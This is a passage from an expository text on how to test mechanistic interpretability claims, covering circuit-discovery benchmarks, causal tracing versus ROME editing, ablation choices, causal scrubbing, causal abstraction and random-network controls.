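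For most models nobody knows the mechanism, so researchers often check whether a method finds the same components as a published circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with CircuitKIT, their software library. They ran six algorithms on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task and compared each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components with 15 heads from the circuit of Wang and colleagues. They also measured faithfulness in two ways, replacing the complement's activations with values from a matched input (patching) or with zeros (ablation):

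| Algorithm | Patching | Ablation | Published heads among the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. It scored 0.894 on patching and 1.000 on ablation, although its top 15 heads included none from the published circuit. This is at most weak evidence that GPT-2 has a second, entirely separate circuit for the task.

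Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLPs, which can't match the published circuit because it contains only heads. The other three are heads, and three picked at random from GPT-2's 144 would miss all 15 published ones about 72% of the time. The faithfulness scores also probably describe a much larger circuit than these 15 components. At the same sparsity setting, a Llama model kept 371 of its 528 components. If the setting kept the same fraction in GPT-2, the circuit had about 109 components and may well have included some of the published heads.

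The published circuit also omits components that affect the model's output. Gupta and colleagues found that resampling GPT-2's first MLP changed the model's answer in 99.9% of cases, but Wang and colleagues did not study that MLP. Some heads outside the circuit also had larger effects than some inside it. A search method that correctly found these components would score lower when compared against the published circuit.

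An experimenter who knows a model's mechanism can tell whether an extra component is a mistake. If a search method disagrees with a published circuit, however, either the method or the earlier study could be wrong. Agreement is still informative, since EAP-GP found ten of the published heads, whereas 15 random components would include only one or two. But a new method may agree with the earlier one because both miss the same things.

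A method's score also depends on the output format the test requires. ACDC was among the best methods on InterpBench but did worst here. Seth and colleagues attribute the poor result to the conversion of ACDC's output, a variable-size set of edges, into a fixed number of components.

### How many explanations fit a small network

Many explanations can pass the usual tests, even in a network small enough to search completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They tested every circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that got every validation example right.

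Next they looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. They allowed any reading of a neuron consistent with its activations and with the readings of the neurons feeding into it. For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so it outputs 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any output above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only outputs above 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

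They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the steps. A match was perfect if swapping a step's value between inputs always had the same effect in the algorithm and the network. After excluding any match that merely narrowed a broader one, they still found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations rose quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

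These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms. The circuits didn't have to be minimal, so a working circuit and the same circuit with a spare connection count as two. The OR and AND readings of the neuron above are also both partial descriptions of a single sum. But the network did pass the test for two different algorithms, so passing it can't show that either is the only correct account. A researcher who finds a circuit that passes therefore needs to search for others before calling it the network's mechanism.

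### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that several explanations may be acceptable if they serve their purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model's answers may not need to choose between explanations. Geng and colleagues similarly judge a circuit by whether it reproduces the model's behaviour, and they allow alternatives to the reference circuit.

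Researchers who take this view still have to test whether an explanation works for their purpose. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the heads and MLPs from a Llama model, using ten methods to choose the least important ones. The methods with higher patching scores tended to leave the model with lower accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result covers only one model and one task, but it shows that a faithful circuit can be a poor guide to which components are safe to remove.

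The other response is to make the tests stricter. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these networks, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. The OR and AND readings would both fail this requirement, because OR does not distinguish outputs of 1 and 2, and AND does not distinguish outputs of 0 and 1.

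More demanding inputs can also help narrow down the explanations, such as points between XOR's four standard inputs or the continuous regions that *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* checks. Training the network to compute more logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Training on noisy inputs reduced the number of valid circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

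Language models learn far more tasks than these networks, which might leave less room for rival explanations, but they also have far more components from which rival explanations can be built. Nobody can list all their circuits to find out which effect is larger. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

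## Choosing a test to fit the hypothesis

An experimenter can use a sound experiment to support a claim it doesn't test. For example, ablating the age part of the small model shows that age matters, but gives no evidence that risk rises steadily with age. The best-known case in language models began with the question of where they store facts.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Causal tracing looks for the activations that carry a fact. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records its activations. They run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer. They then repeat the noisy run while restoring the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

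(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy),

where p is the probability of "Seattle".

On average, the MLPs with the largest effects were in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. ROME, an editing method introduced alongside causal tracing in 2022, therefore edits facts there. It makes a rank-one change to the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption behind this choice one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at nine layers with the success of using ROME at the same layer to insert a false answer. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

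(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

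ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for the tracing effect to explain. That can't be the whole reason for the result, because they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer left much of the variance unexplained (it accounted for 58.5% on average), yet the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points.

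The goal of making the model give the true answer when the subject was noisy closely matched causal tracing. Tracing effects were most useful for this goal, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using them to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where information travels during a run, as causal tracing does, is a different problem from finding where a change of weights will alter the model's answer. They don't think their result invalidates causal tracing, which had correctly identified the last token of the subject as a good place to edit. Their experiments used short factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

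### Later work on editing and location

Researchers often edit a part of a model to confirm that it does a certain job. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this reasoning on an earlier study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. The earlier study had chosen 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads because a simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones using their activations. Adding a vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch first confirmed that the same procedure worked much better on these heads than on random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

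In this comparison, the vectors came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so the random heads may have received worse vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit for each set. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning that could change every head. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found that editing any one of five was enough. None of the five was good at telling true answers from false ones. A random baseline is fair only if the random parts receive an equally good intervention.

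Later studies of factual editing mostly agree with Hase and colleagues. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, looked for a single layer that would work well for a whole dataset. On a set of biographical facts, editing the best fixed layer of GPT-2 XL had a success rate of 82.6%, compared with 68.9% for the layer that causal tracing selected. In Gemma 3 12B, the rates were 85.4% and 68.2%. They picked the best layer using the test results, which gave it an advantage, but layers chosen on other data usually did well too.

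*Moir* (2026), an editing method, still uses causal tracing to select its layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports slightly more reliable edits at layers chosen by tracing (95.2%) than at the last three layers (94.8%), but the last three layers are a weak comparison. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that the region with large tracing effects overlapped with the best region for editing without matching it exactly, so they chose layers by measuring the edits directly.

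Causal tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact, depending on how the question is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20 for three ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. Causal tracing therefore seems reasonable for finding the general region that carries facts, but unreliable for choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Does each question have a correct ablation?

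Miller and colleagues re-tested the indirect-object circuit and concluded that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. In an online discussion of their results, a reader argued that a clear enough question has one correct ablation. For example, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation, because the circuit then has to supply everything. A member of the team agreed and said they had been trying to make the same point.

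The reader also asked whether mean ablation is ever more than a cheap approximation to resampling. The author replied that resampling costs no more, and that it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. But the reader had been thinking of a more expensive procedure, which runs the model with many different replacements and averages the results. If x stands for the circuit's activations, y for the activations outside it and f for the model's output, the three options are:

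- f(x, E[y]), mean ablation;
- f(x, y′), resample ablation with one random replacement y′;
- E[f(x, y′)], the average over many replacements.

On the reader's view, the first two are estimates of the third that take little compute. The mean's accuracy as an estimate depends on which output is measured. For a non-smoker in the small model, fixing the age part at its mean gives a score of −0.5, which is also the average score over many random replacements. But fixing it at the mean never raises the flag, while random replacements raise it a quarter of the time.

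The reader added that "mean ablation" is an incomplete description until the experimenter says which inputs were averaged. An average over general web text would remove the information that a name comes next, which an average over the three-name sentences would keep. A precise hypothesis settles many of these choices because it specifies which information shouldn't matter.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) derives the replacements from the hypothesis. The experimenter draws the hypothesis as a simple graph and matches its nodes to parts of the model. They run the model on an input, but replace each matched part's activation with its activation on another input that has the same value at the corresponding node. If an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any input. They work backwards from the output and make all the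 permitted replacements in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the small model's age part depends only on how far someone is from 50. Swapping the activations of a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old should then change nothing. The swap has no effect in the real model, because the age part outputs 2 for both. In a model built on the rival hypothesis, the outputs are 0 and 2, and replacing each person's activation with that of someone equally far from 50 on the other side would change half of the answers.

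The test also rejects hypotheses that leave out something important. If the age part depended only on whether someone was over 50, replacing a 52-year-old's activation with a 70-year-old's would make no difference. With these swaps, agreement is only 62.5%, no better than with random swaps, because the output still ranges from 0 to 2 within each half of the population.

However, the rival hypothesis passes when applied to the real model. It gives every age a different value, so it permits swaps only between people of the same age, which never change anything. Causal scrubbing tests which inputs a hypothesis treats as equivalent, but not what values it gives them. Redwood Research acknowledges that this doesn't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

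The researchers tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Two versions of their explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and a more detailed version that combined them preserved 72%. For induction in a two-layer model, the simple two-head explanation preserved only 35%. Adding more routes for information to the explanation raised this to 86%.

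The method also requires exact matches, so it can't swap two inputs whose values are only close. It can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. It can overrate a hypothesis that omits a part of the model that suppresses the right answer, because scrubbing that part improves the model's performance.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote of such percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The team stopped working on interpretability partly because of the low scores, and Shlegeris now prefers to judge research on model internals by whether it helps with a practical task. In the same discussion, another researcher reported that an existing explanation of modular addition had held up well under a similar test.

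### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction compares the model with a proposed algorithm. The experimenter picks a variable V in the algorithm and a part P of the model that supposedly carries it. They take two inputs, a base and a source, and run both the algorithm and the model on the base. In the algorithm, they set V to its value on the source, and in the model, they set P to its activation on the source. The outputs should then match. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which they do:

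IIA = share of pairs (b, s) with A(b; V ← V(s)) = M(b; P ← P(s)),

where A is the algorithm, M is the model, b is the base and s is the source.

In the small model, the proposed algorithm might calculate a person's distance from 50, multiply it by 0.1, add smoking and compare the total with 1.5. Suppose the base is a 50-year-old non-smoker and the source is a 30-year-old. Swapping in the source's values changes the algorithm's distance to 20 and the model's age part to 2, so both raise the flag. The rival algorithm calculates 0.05·(a − 30), which is 0 for the source, so it wrongly predicts no flag. Over all pairs, the true algorithm has an IIA of 100% and the rival 62.5%. Unlike causal scrubbing, this test can reject the rival, because it compares the model's output with the algorithm's.

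Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that the experimenter has to decide which matches to test and may miss the real structure by testing the wrong ones. Distributed alignment search reduces the guesswork by learning the match, but it may find a direction that can control the output without being the one the model normally uses.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this problem can occur even in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, so the network copies x to the output through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

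Suppose an experimenter patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in GPT-2. They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, which could explain why ROME works in layers that don't seem to store the fact it edits.

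Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions and regard them as real facts about the network. Makelov and colleagues compared each patch with one that used only the part of its direction that can affect the output. By that standard, even the third unit looks suspicious, because the restricted patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. In GPT-2, the MLP patches had an IIA of at most 4.2%, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any relevant variable.

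The criticism of the standard seems right, but the problem remains. No input to the three-unit network produces the activations (3, 2, 1), so the successful patch is evidence about what could control the output, not about what normally controls it.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear maps between activations and variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this limit, a network can match any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different set of activations in each layer. A flexible map can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and output activations that produce that answer.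 Because the map computes the algorithm, the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

They also trained such maps on Pythia models of several sizes. The proposed algorithm for the indirect-object task checked the order of the names and then chose one. With a flexible enough map, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. A high IIA from a flexible map is therefore very weak evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

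Testing on new inputs helps. The map's IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in its training data. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps if the experimenter has reason to think the model represents the variable linearly, but they don't offer a general rule for how flexible a map should be. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although there are examples in small networks. Linear maps seem a sensible default, as long as the experimenter also runs the same search on a network with random weights.

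*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of control for interpretability in general. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. In the paper's own example, a classifier judges the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the activations of a language model with random weights. If a method finds a mechanism in a network that has none, it provides little evidence when it finds one in a trained network. The control can take little compute, since 20 randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 5%.

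### Matching claims to tests

The table below lists a suitable test for each kind of claim. The control for specificity comes from neuropsychology. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to evaluating circuits, recommends ablating each of several circuits and scoring the model on every task each time. Damage to one task alone could mean that the task is fragile, so the strongest result is that ablating each circuit damages its own task and leaves the others intact. For necessity and sufficiency, the random subgraphs should at least connect input to output, as Shi and colleagues' did.

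| Claim about the part | Prediction | Fitting test | Control | Result that would refute it | Tempting test that can't decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is necessary | The behaviour fails without it | Ablate the part | Ablate connected random subgraphs of the same size | The behaviour survives | Ablating everything else |
| It is sufficient | The behaviour survives with only this part | Ablate the complement, on new inputs | Keep connected random subgraphs instead | The behaviour fails | Ablating the part |
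| It is minimal | Every smaller version fails | Test all subsets, or as many joint removals as possible | Check that the whole part passes | A smaller version works | Removing components one at a time |
| It is specific to a task | Other tasks survive its removal | Ablate several circuits and score each on every task | Circuits for the other tasks | Other tasks suffer as much | Measuring damage to one task |
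| It computes a given function | Its outputs match the function throughout a stated range | Sample inputs, especially where rival functions differ | Score the rivals on the same inputs | A mismatch larger than the tolerance | Comparing averages, or ablation |
| It carries a given variable | Swapping its activation has the same effect as changing the variable | Interchange interventions with a simple map, on new inputs | Repeat the search on random networks | The outputs don't follow the algorithm | Training a classifier to read the variable |
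| It sets where the answer switches | Altering it moves the boundary as predicted | Locate the boundary before and after altering the part | Alter a different part by the same amount | The boundary stays put or moves elsewhere | Accuracy on random inputs |
| It contributes a given amount | A stated replacement changes the output by that amount | Make the replacement across a stated population | Make comparable replacements elsewhere | The effect falls outside the stated interval | The gradient at one input |
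| It depends on the exact value of a weight | Small changes to the weight change the output | Change the weight by degrees | Change other weights of similar size | The output stays the same throughout the stated range | Removing the part entirely |

### Testing the U-shaped curve

The hypothesis "These units create a U-shaped risk curve with its minimum at 50" contains several claims. "Create" means the curve depends on the two ReLU units and nothing else. "U-shaped" means the score falls and then rises, and "minimum at 50" gives the turning point. "Risk" has to mean the model's score here, because experiments on the model alone can't establish how age affects people's health.

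For the small model, a derivation from the formula would be enough. An experimenter who didn't have the formula could write down this plan before running anything:

- **Part:** the two ReLU units and the weights connecting them to the sum.
- **Inputs:** every whole-number age from 30 to 70, for smokers and non-smokers.
- **Measurement:** the score z, first with the units intact and then with their outputs fixed at their means.
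- **Prediction:** with the units intact, z falls with every year up to 50 and rises with every year after it. At 30 and at 70, z is at least 1 higher than at 50. With the units fixed, z doesn't vary with age.
- **Refutation:** a step in the wrong direction, a difference of less than 1 at either end, or a score that still varies with age when the units are fixed.

The threshold of 1 is the amount smoking adds to the score, so the plan requires age to matter at least as much as smoking. Without a threshold, someone who found a difference of 0.01 could call the curve U-shaped. For a language model, whose answers vary with wording, the plan should also fix the number of prompts and require the confidence interval to lie above the threshold.

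The real model passes the test after 164 runs, with a difference of 2 at both ends. A model built on the rival hypothesis fails at the first step because its score rises between 30 and 31.

A model that used the best-fitting parabola would also pass, correctly, because the parabola is U-shaped with its minimum at 50. The experimenter would need a stricter plan, with a tolerance for each output, to claim that the units compute 0.1·|a − 50|. With whole-number ages, the experimenter can also locate the minimum only to between 49 and 51, even assuming the curve has a single turning point, and the plan makes no prediction for a 90-year-old.

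*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly advises researchers to state in their papers which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The paper accepts that someone could choose these to favour a preferred explanation, but stating them lets readers see the choice. It exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them. A hypothesis from such work needs a test on inputs that didn't suggest it.

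### When methods disagree

If two methods seem to disagree, it helps to write down what each hypothesis predicts for each method. In the small model, the true function and the rival predict the same ablation results and variance shares, but different outputs at age 30. One sample at age 30 can therefore distinguish the two functions, which no number of ablation results can do.

Sometimes the methods measure different things and both results can be right, as with causal tracing and editing. In other cases, one result explains the other. For example, Wang and Veitch's second comparison suggested that the chosen heads did better because of better vectors.

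The disagreement may also be noise. Repeating both measurements with new prompts and random seeds would show whether it is. If the disagreement persists, perhaps no explanation of the kind being considered fits the model well, or several fit equally well. If several do, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, since picking one would hide the ambiguity.

A disagreement between tests can also suggest the next experiment. If removing a part barely changes the model's answer, but inserting that part's activation from another input reverses the answer, the model may have a backup for the part. Removing the part and the suspected backup together would test this.
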